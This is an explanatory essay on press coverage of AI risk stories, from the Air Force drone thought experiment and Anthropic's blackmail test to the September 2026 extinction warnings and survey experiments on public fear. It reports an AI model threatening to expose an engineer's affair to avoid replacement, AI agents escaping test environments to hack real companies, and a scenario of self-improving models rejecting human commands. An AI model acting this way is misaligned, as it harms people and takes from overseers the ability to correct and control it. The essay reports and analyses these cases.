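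Vice's page shows that editors changed the story three times in less than eleven hours. At 8:37 that evening, they put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline to make clear that nobody had died. At 12:55 a.m. they changed the headline again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m. they added a statement from the society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society also put a notice on its own page that day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. But Channel 4 found that Vice's article had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours of publication.

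Vice was less careless than this suggests. It had a named senior officer speaking on the record, as reported by a respectable professional body, which is more than many AI stories have. The society also backed the story at first, saying Hamilton had meant a simulated test, not a live one. But the society knew only what Hamilton had told its audience, and as Channel 4 pointed out, the whole claim came from one person.

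Nobody had evidence of the test itself, such as a date, a document or a second witness. Reporters at the military news site The War Zone wrote in an article, now titled *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, that they did not know when the test had taken place or what kind of simulation it was. They also wondered how a drone that needed human permission to strike could have attacked anyone without it. They sent questions to the Air Force but published before it answered. The conference had ended a week earlier, so they would have lost little by waiting another day except the chance to publish early.

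The denial from Air Force headquarters was not conclusive on its own because, as The War Zone noted, its press office might not know about an obscure computer simulation at a base in Florida. Hamilton's retraction is stronger evidence, even though, as an officer, he may have felt pressure to make it after the Air Force publicly contradicted him.

Researchers do take the problem in Hamilton's story seriously. A system that earns points for a result may find ways of earning them that its designers never wanted. Hamilton said that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to know it. He may be right, but a simulation in which the program found the strategy itself would have been some evidence that such programs do this. In a thought experiment a person decides what the drone does, so the story can explain the worry but isn't an example of it happening.

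### Anthropic's blackmail test, 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report, the *System Card* (2025). In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

Some newsrooms told readers at once that the blackmail took place in an experiment. Semafor did so with two words in its headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) left the setting out of the headline but mentioned the fictional emails in the text. Fortune (2025) also left the setting out of its headline, but called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in the article.

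Other reports made the blackmail sound like something that had happened at Anthropic's offices. The Decoder used the headline "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced". International Business Times UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* opens by describing a model that threatened "engineers who tried to deactivate it" during safety testing. Readers would naturally take these engineers to be Anthropic's own staff.

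Five weeks later, some reporting still left out the setting. Urbain (2025) wrote *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* for the news agency AFP, and Fortune's headline for the article mentioned stress-testing. But the photo caption described the model as "blackmailing an engineer" under threat of being unplugged, with no indication that the engineer was fictional. Readers often see only a headline and a picture, so it is unwise to leave the main qualification to the body of the article.

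Some coverage also blurred why Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, which was mainly the risk that the model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. The Decoder opened by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical after tests revealed escape attempts and blackmail. It explained the purpose of the safeguards in the next paragraph, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have thought that the test results had prompted them. Axios stated the main reason clearly before turning to the blackmail.

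The opposite mistake is to decide that an artificial test shows nothing because its scenario is fictional. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica made a more thoughtful version of this argument in August 2025. Edwards thought that theatrical scenarios explained the alarming results, because researchers had written a drama in which blackmail was the obvious next move, and a model trained on human stories had continued it. Edwards objected to talk of AI rebelling, but still saw a reason to be careful about where people use such systems.

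Anthropic's test can't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but it does show that the model's training had not ruled blackmail out. A car crash test is also artificial and doesn't show how often drivers hit walls, but manufacturers still learn from it what happens to the passengers. The model's motives matter less than Edwards' argument suggests, because a threat that a program sends while imitating a thriller could do as much damage as one that it "means".

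Anthropic published a larger study in June, which the programmer Simon Willison described. The researchers tested 16 models, including some from other companies, and found the problem was not unique to Claude. That makes the result hard to dismiss as a quirk of one model or a stunt to promote it. But Anthropic designed these tests too, and it warned, in a passage Fortune quoted, that real uses "typically offer much more nuanced alternatives" than the tests allowed.

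Some reporters left the test setting, which the system card had described, out of their headline or opening sentence. Others dismissed the result without asking what the test was meant to measure. Reporters could have avoided both mistakes by writing something like "In a test designed to tempt it, the model often chose blackmail."

### Reports that progress was stalling, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg and Reuters published similar stories within days. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, to the effect that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.)

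These reports hold up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception. But Sutskever had been talking about one method, and the same Reuters article described another, which trains models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had already released an early version of one such model, o1.

Others who repeated the story often lost this distinction. In his December 2024 essay for Platformer, Newton set out the sceptics' argument that making models larger has begun to bring diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore probably never earn back its investment. The November reporting supported the first claim but not the second, because a limit on one method is permanent for the field only if nobody finds another.

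The second round came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users were disappointed, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist, asked in the New Yorker, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" He argued that companies had turned from building much bigger models to refining the ones they had, and that, judging by GPT-5, refinement would bring only modest gains.

The table separates what reporters could have known at the time from what came later. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

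| | Signs of a stall | Signs of progress already public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Orion's small gain over GPT-4; Sutskever's remark about pre-training | The early version of o1, released in September | In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, against about 2% for earlier models |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's small gain over o3; a best score of about 5% on the new Tier 4 in July | Gold-medal scores by two companies' models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems; METR's test of GPT-5 | By September 2026 the best score on Tier 4 was 97.6% |

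The last column shows what happened later, and nobody writing in August 2025 could have known about the 97.6%. A score of 5% fit both a technology near its limit and one about to improve quickly. The o3 result also looked better in December than it did later, because the version OpenAI released the following April scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch revised Tier 4 between the two scores in the bottom row, but the rise is far too large for the revision to explain.

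The middle column is a fair basis for criticism. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the evaluator METR published an estimate of the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about 137 minutes, compared with about 92 for o3, which OpenAI had released 3.7 months earlier. METR had previously found that this length doubled roughly every seven months. The growth that trend predicts over 3.7 months, and the growth METR measured, were:

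$$\text{predicted: } 2^{3.7/7} \approx 1.44 \qquad \text{measured: } \frac{137}{92} \approx 1.49$$

GPT-5 was therefore almost exactly on the trend. Both estimates were very uncertain, so they don't prove that progress was steady, but they showed no sign of a stall. Most reporters who saw a stall had chosen the wrong comparison. They compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, or with the expectations that OpenAI had created. Sam Altman had likened using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD. By that standard an ordinary improvement looked like a failure, so a company's hype can lead reporters to underestimate its technology as well as overestimate it.

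Altman had also responded to the 2024 stories by posting "there is no wall". Reporters had good reason to discount this because he had so much money at stake, but he turned out to be right. A source's financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and some was available in August 2025.

The suggestion that AI might not get much better proved wrong within about a year, but the FrontierMath result doesn't refute everything the pessimists wrote. The benchmark's problems have answers that a computer can check, which suits the way companies train reasoning models, and a model could master them and still be an unreliable office assistant. Newport was also partly asking whether AI would transform the economy, which a mathematics test can't show.

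No one had to correct these articles. Editors could fix the drone story overnight because it contained a false statement about an event, but an essay about whether progress has stopped contains nothing to retract, even if progress turns out to have continued. Because errors of this kind are much less likely to be recorded, lists of famous media mistakes probably include too few of them. In 2022, months before ChatGPT, American newspapers told readers to expect less of AI, and such lists seldom mention it.

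### Should reporters cover what AI can do now, or where it is heading?

Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow News in 2026 that a "healthy press" needs to focus on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. Technology companies make this hard because they are always looking towards the next thing. Warzel still considers it part of a journalist's job to ask AI executives about their forecasts, such as when they announce that their products will put most people out of work.

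His rule would have helped with the drone story, because a reporter who asks what is possible now must find out whether the test took place. It also counts against the stories about AI stalling, because "AI will not get much better" is as much a claim about the future as "AI will escape our control", though it sounds more sober.

Newton argues that habitual scepticism leaves readers unprepared. He wrote his essay after a conference in Berkeley, where he noticed an "enormous disconnect" between outside critics of AI and people who work on it and fear it. To show how quickly the outsiders' criticisms go out of date, he cites a cycle the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2022. A new model impresses people, a critic finds simple tasks it fails, a later model does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

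Newton and Warzel disagree less than it first appears. Newton's readers had asked him to avoid predictions and report daily developments, and he took their advice. Much of his case that AI is important is a list of things it had already done in 2024, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with a motor neurone disease and detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He kept a file of such stories, and it grew faster as the year went on. Reporters can partly establish a technology's direction by comparing this year's results with last year's, and they need to predict only how long the trend will last.

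Marcus doubted the growth would last. "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't," he told Newton. The warning is sound, but a reporter can't use it to predict when the growth will stop. Marcus also expected AI to keep improving, and thought any improvement in generative AI would probably come from something beyond more data and computing power. Training models to reason was arguably one such addition. His detailed view was therefore more accurate than his statement that AI was "wildly overhyped" and would "soon flame out", which is easier for a reporter to quote.

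In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus granted that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but considered it among the most poorly thought out that Newton had written. Others objected to Newton sorting critics into two camps. Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine groups, as Willison (2024) reported. Riley put Willison among the "technical" sceptics, who think AI's abilities and limitations are worth understanding and who enjoy finding its flaws. That group does not fit Newton's description of people uninterested in what AI can do.

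Ignoring sceptics can also do harm. One sceptic argued in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that critics of technology often get no hearing until the harm is too obvious to ignore, and sometimes too late to reverse. Some critics have damaged their careers by speaking up. Karpf thinks some scepticism helps people see where the story of AI is going. The writer Max Read saw Newton's essay as an early part of a backlash against AI's critics, which followed a backlash against AI itself.

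The charge that the press underestimates AI has more support now than when Hashim made it at the end of 2024, because much of what sceptics doubted has since happened. But The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported a real slowdown in one method, and the press made far too much of Facebook's bots and the Air Force's drone. Nobody seems to have measured which error is more common. Researchers could do this by collecting predictions from news articles about what AI would or wouldn't do within a year, then checking them once the year was over.

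Another difficulty with Warzel's rule is that "now" means different things inside and outside an AI company. OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 with an experimental model, and did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Coverage limited to what the public could use in August would have been well supported but out of date. Including the unreleased model would have given a better idea of what was coming, but reporters could not have tried it themselves.

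## How did the press report the extinction warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, several people who build AI publicly warned that it might kill everyone within a decade. Reporters could check who had said so and which colleagues agreed, but not the forecast itself. Critics of the coverage disagree about what reporters should have done instead.

### From a resignation to the evening news

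The warnings followed a summer of hacks by AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, PBS reported. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

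Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal, and To Vima republished the Journal's report.

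That night Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

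Some reports disagree about the dates. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates Coxon's post to Monday, but it was published on Tuesday. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates Hubinger's reply to the following day, which is probably correct in European time.

Axios alone published at least four articles about the warnings on Wednesday 9 September. By Monday 14 September, the story led the evening newscasts of ABC and NBC, according to Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026).

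### How far the warning travelled

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views on X after two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Posts about two similar resignations drew far fewer, according to figures from Lichtenberg. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, about a twenty-fifth of Coxon's total, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in 48 hours.

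X counts how often it displays a post, so one person can add several views. Lichtenberg overlooks this when describing the audience as more than 100 million accounts. The figures also measure interest in the post, not the amount of journalism about it. Counting articles before and after 8 September, as Ryazanov and colleagues did for the launch of ChatGPT, would measure coverage much better. But the story did spread beyond the technology press. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, is in a group chat with reporters who don't cover it, and one of them asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse".

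Amrith Ramkumar, who wrote the Wall Street Journal report, gave three reasons in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026): Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, his claims were severe, and they came after several hacks. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres since the earlier resignations, so more of them were ready to believe the worst of AI companies.

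Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering cause, an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. Here is how that could work in newsrooms, with invented numbers. Suppose each editor's private opinion about whether a story deserves to lead the news is right 60% of the time. Two editors have independently decided to lead with it, and a third privately thinks they are wrong. If the odds were even to begin with, the odds that the story deserves to lead are now

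$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.5$$

The third editor should therefore ignore that private doubt and lead with the story too. The fourth editor learns nothing from the third one's decision and faces the same odds, as does every later editor, so ten newscasts would be no better evidence than two.

Nobody has shown that editors or readers behaved like this in September. Lichtenberg argues that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not in itself evidence that his warning was more credible than Sharma's or Geoffrey Hinton's.

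### Five reports of the same warning

The Wall Street Journal published its report before Hubinger replied. The BBC's report, which Nairobi Law Monthly republished, began with Hubinger. The table compares both reports with Nolan's article for Fortune, the PBS News Hour interview and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| | Whose views of the danger | Evidence of danger | Dissent | Policy |
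|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Coxon, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman | Hacks by AI models | None about extinction | A bill to ban superintelligence; the lack of federal rules |
| BBC | Hubinger, Coxon, Pachocki | Hacks; Anthropic's August safety report | None | The July staff letter |
| Nolan | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki | Hacks; a 2022 survey of researchers | None about extinction | Pachocki's support for binding rules |
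| PBS News Hour | Coxon and Hubinger, as described by Ramkumar | Hacks | The charge that companies warn of doom to shape regulation | Why agreement is hard, within the US and with China |
| Axios | Coxon, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and others | Leaps in autonomy and hacking ability | The charge of "fear marketing" | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban |

Almost everyone whose view of the danger appears in these reports worked for an AI company or used to, and many had a stake in AI. In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, that kind of sourcing went with favourable articles. In September it produced alarming ones, but readers again heard little from independent people who could judge the claim.

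The BBC quoted Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, but only about a separate report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Another version of the story, on GDN Online, quoted Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations. She was "shocked" by the posts and suspected that some of this could be "PR and marketing".

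Ramkumar was the only guest on the PBS programme, so it repeated the Wall Street Journal's reporting, but he gave the clearest account of what the researchers feared. In the scenario he described, AI models begin to train and improve themselves, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and some learn to reject human commands. If such a model could also direct robots or swarms of drones, it might conclude that it does not need people to achieve its objectives. Ramkumar stressed that this was a worst case, and that the researchers did not necessarily consider it likely.

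He was less careful about Coxon's finances, saying that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game" when Coxon still owned shares or similar equity in OpenAI. Coxon disclosed this the same day in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The most important omission was Hubinger's statement that the risk from existing models was "low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI could build smarter versions of itself. The BBC put this in its second paragraph, but Nolan, PBS and the Axios article in the table left it out. Without it, a reader who sees "10%" beside an account of this summer's hacks may easily think that Hubinger was describing the programs people already use.

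Some word choices also presented an opinion as a fact. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Fox Business used the more restrained "says" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), but the article's title for browsers and search engines begins "Senior Anthropic official admits". Both "acknowledged" and "admits" imply that the claim is true, but Hubinger had made a forecast.

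### Did anyone claim that software was sentient?

The technology writer Karl Bode criticized the coverage most angrily, in two long articles. The first, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), argues that Coxon expected software to gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. Ten days later, Bode accused the press of telling the public that software had already become aware.

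Neither the reports in the table nor the parts of Coxon's post that reporters quoted contain such a claim. South First quoted his warning about "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". That warning is about ability. A chess program can beat the world champion without being aware of anything, and a program could presumably break into a power station without awareness too. The PBS presenter, Geoff Bennett, told viewers that the researchers did not mean a chatbot "out to kill everybody".

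Coxon came closest to the claim when he told Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. Researchers use such language when a model's behaviour or written reasoning shows that it has recognised a test. It doesn't imply feelings, but a reader new to this usage could easily take it to mean that the model is conscious. Coxon also said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", a remark that CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* carries among its related stories. The Wall Street Journal wrote of AI systems adopting "nefarious goals". Bode is wrong about what the researchers and reporters claimed, but has a fair complaint about their wording.

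Bode also accepts more of the danger than the headline suggests. In the first article, Bode grants that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or dismantle an energy grid, and that the new speed of automated hacking is frightening. So Bode accepts the risk of catastrophic misuse but rejects the risk of losing control of AI. That position is serious and doesn't depend on whether software can be conscious.

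### What evidence was public?

"Zero evidence" is Bode's other main charge. Whether it holds depends on which claim needed the evidence.

There was good evidence that AI models sometimes do harmful things nobody requested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks by their own systems. Manx Radio reported that Anthropic revealed a fourth security incident involving Claude the same week, which dated from January. Bode argues that hacking software had merely done what its makers programmed it to do. This is partly right, because the companies were testing the models' ability to hack, but the models broke into real companies outside the tests. Marks wrote that "no one asked them to do this".

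The evidence that developers can't reliably control their models was mostly testimony. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In its August safety report, which the BBC quoted, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does its own research to be low, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". A company has little reason to publish such doubts unless it holds them, but outsiders still have to rely on its account of its own tests.

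The public had no evidence for the figure of 10% within a decade beyond Hubinger's word. He called it a personal view, and none of the reports explains how he arrived at it. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5%. When the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. But the survey questions set no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. The narrower question also, oddly, received the higher answer, though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Such numbers are better read as signs of serious worry than as measurements of the risk.

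Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning, but Coxon had accused two companies of irresponsibility without producing any. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and feared that the resulting anxiety would lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company and was therefore "not blowing the whistle".

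Coxon's interview with Axios supports Krietzberg. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". That is an argument about incentives, which anyone can assess without secret documents, so the word "whistleblower" in Axios' headline is misleading.

Forlini goes too far in complaining that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do beyond urging other researchers to think about their work. According to CTech, Coxon suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and Ramkumar told PBS viewers that Coxon wanted an international agreement to slow down. Both ideas lack detail, but they gave reporters something to question him about.

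### Four months at Anthropic

Bode mocks the press for trusting Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". The figure is correct but understates his experience, because he had worked on training advanced models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI.

Four months at Anthropic is not long to judge whether the company behaves responsibly, and he reported no misconduct there. His short stay matters much less for his claim that colleagues privately feared extinction, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Length of service is nearly irrelevant to the forecast, because even someone with ten years at Anthropic would not have seen a superintelligent system.

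Coxon trained models and did not specialise in safety, and reporters could have emphasised this more. He knew at first hand how quickly models were improving, but Hubinger was the best person to explain how to control them, which is why Hubinger's reply added so much to the story.

Bode's second article also criticises reporters for never asking Coxon whom he had voted for, because a vote for Donald Trump would have made him partly responsible for weak regulation. The Wall Street Journal had described Coxon as British, so he presumably couldn't vote in American elections. Coxon's remarks on Fox News give Bode better grounds for doubting his political judgement. He praised Trump as someone who could make a deal with China and agreed with him that doomsday predictions about global warming were exaggerated. Neither opinion shows that Coxon was wrong about AI, but both were relevant to viewers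 who were relying on his judgement.

### Who stood to gain?

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Bode thinks that doomsday talk helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, because a product that might end the world would have to be powerful.

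If the posts were marketing, they had drawbacks. Hall said she would "plead with investors not to invest" in a company with such values. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who had wondered in 2025 whether AI would get much better, titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The posts could still benefit the company, since some investors may hear only that the technology is enormously powerful. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, and nobody has produced evidence that it planned them.

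Coxon's own interests were mixed. Forlini admired him for giving up his Anthropic shares, but he had none to give up, because employees receive their first equity after six months and he left after four. He did have equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale, and this gave him a reason to want investors to stay optimistic about AI. He argued against that interest when he accused OpenAI of not taking the stakes seriously. Reporters should still have mentioned his OpenAI equity, because the claim that he had nothing to gain was a large part of the case for believing him.

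Some critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of this, as Ramkumar explained on PBS. Bode expects the alarm to produce protectionist AI laws. Bonilla wrote on the conservative site NewsBusters that the "Elitist Media" appear to have begun campaigning for regulatory capture by echoing "hysterical fears".

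Bode, Sacks and Bonilla rarely agree, and their shared suspicion has some basis, because expensive safety rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But the suspicion fits some proposals much better than others. The bill that Sanders had introduced the week before would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of new models until a regulator had written rules. A company seeking a $2 trillion valuation would be very unlikely to want that. To test the theory, a reporter would have to ask which rules Anthropic supported and what they would cost its competitors.

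Bonilla's accusation against the networks is weaker, since leading a newscast with people's fears is not campaigning for a law. Bonilla more usefully compares the networks, writing that ABC and NBC echoed the fears, while CBS took a "more nuanced approach" to the same top story and let viewers decide for themselves. This is one writer's opinion of three broadcasts, but it suggests that editors could choose how to tell the story, even under the pressure towards alarm created by 150 million views.

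Bode argues that news organisations gained too, because doomsday stories let them chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful, and that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the coverage. The reports in the table support the complaint about corruption but not the one about deregulation. The Wall Street Journal reported that there were no federal AI regulations and that the Trump administration preferred a "light-touch approach", and Ramkumar mentioned on PBS that members of Congress did not agree on what the rules should be.

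### The case that the coverage was justified, or overdue

Stanciuc, writing for The Next Web, thought Hubinger's post was important because he was responsible for alignment science at a leading company and had publicly described the state of that work while still employed there. Jack Hopkins, a newsletter writer, made a similar argument in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). He wrote that the detail that "should stop you cold" is that nobody at Anthropic denied Coxon's account.

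Stanciuc also saw a problem that a search for misconduct would miss. The researchers believe the danger is real, but each company fears that if it stops, a less careful rival will take the lead. Reporters don't need a screenshot of an executive ignoring a warning to cover that, because the people involved describe it openly. Forlini's demand for receipts suits a story about wrongdoing, but the news here was the reasoning the companies had already stated.

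Stanciuc overstated one detail. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, but Stanciuc claimed it was not on a path to a solution at all.

Axios argued that the story was serious by comparing it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. Engineers can base such an estimate on crashes and tests, but Hubinger had no past extinctions to draw on. Axios explained that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That uncertainty is a weak reason for calm, because even if the true figure were 1%, almost nobody would board the aircraft and most people would expect newspapers to report the risk.

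Support also came from the political left, where one might have expected Bode's criticism to prevail. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reported the resignation sympathetically and quoted Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, who said that most "tech geeks" don't resign because their technology could end humanity. Even Forlini saw value in the vague post, because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak without having to supply all the proof themselves.

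Another criticism is that the coverage came late. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, wrote that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently, after which "most people could die". Such views had been common among AI researchers for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned of them publicly the same year. At the end of 2024 Hashim complained that most journalists scoffed at talk of AGI, but none of the five reports in the table took that tone.

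The Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan was less satisfied. The summary above his column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), says the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". That description fits the five reports, which told readers that experts were frightened but not what evidence would change Hubinger's estimate.

The defenders also have to explain why Coxon's warning deserved so much more attention than Sharma's had in February. The public mood had changed, which made people more willing to listen but has no bearing on the danger. An editor could reasonably have given the story more prominence because of the hacks, which were the best new evidence that AI companies could lose control of their own models. By the same reasoning, the hacks deserved at least as much attention as one researcher's resignation.

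## Does coverage change what people fear, and does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of alarmist coverage tend to claim that news about extinction both frightens people and makes them care less about harms such as discrimination and fraud. In three large experiments from 2024, extinction headlines made readers slightly more worried about extinction but didn't reliably lower their concern about present harms. Those experiments measured only readers' opinions, though. Many critics are worried that extinction draws newsroom space, research money and lawmakers' time away from other harms, and there is much less evidence about that.

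### Worried readers and frightening news

If a survey found that people who follow AI news closely fear AI more than people who ignore it, that alone would not show that the news frightened them. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to click on stories about it, and a person whose job looks threatened may both read more and worry more.

In a YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The gap is easy to misinterpret. Using a chatbot may make people more concerned about extinction because they see what it can do, but frequent users may also be younger or hear more about AI. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some other possible causes of extinction, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI, although both groups worried about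 nuclear weapons almost equally.

To rule out such explanations, researchers have to decide at random who reads what.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses before each study, which makes it harder to choose hypotheses afterwards to fit the results.

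Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening text. Each group read about only one subject: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject, not in the newspaper's tone or politics.

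Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They came to think this question mixed up different things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They used all three measures in the third study.

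People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential disasters, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a small effect. An average rise of 0.28 could mean that 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 points, which is smaller relative to the scale and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

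So headlines can change what people fear, at least for as long as it takes to finish a questionnaire. Outside a study, people see such headlines for weeks, along with rebuttals and jokes about them. Showing people five headlines in one sitting can't establish whether repetition would make the effect much larger or whether people would get used to the headlines and stop reacting.

### Polls before and after September 2026

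The extinction warnings that began on 8 September 2026 were a much larger exposure, and pollsters soon reported growing concern. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared two weeks after the warnings began. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to that week's warnings.

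Finding an effect of the coverage, though, requires a poll question asked in identical words shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Such questions are hard to find. The data publisher Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment.

Polls by Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, come closest to testing whether coverage changes what people fear. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. By this measure, three weeks of headlines about the end of humanity had no visible effect. The larger change came earlier. Bloomberg described the March figure as an 11%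 increase on April 2025, presumably meaning percentage points.

People did not feel better informed as their worry grew that year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share who said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI went from 47% to 45%.

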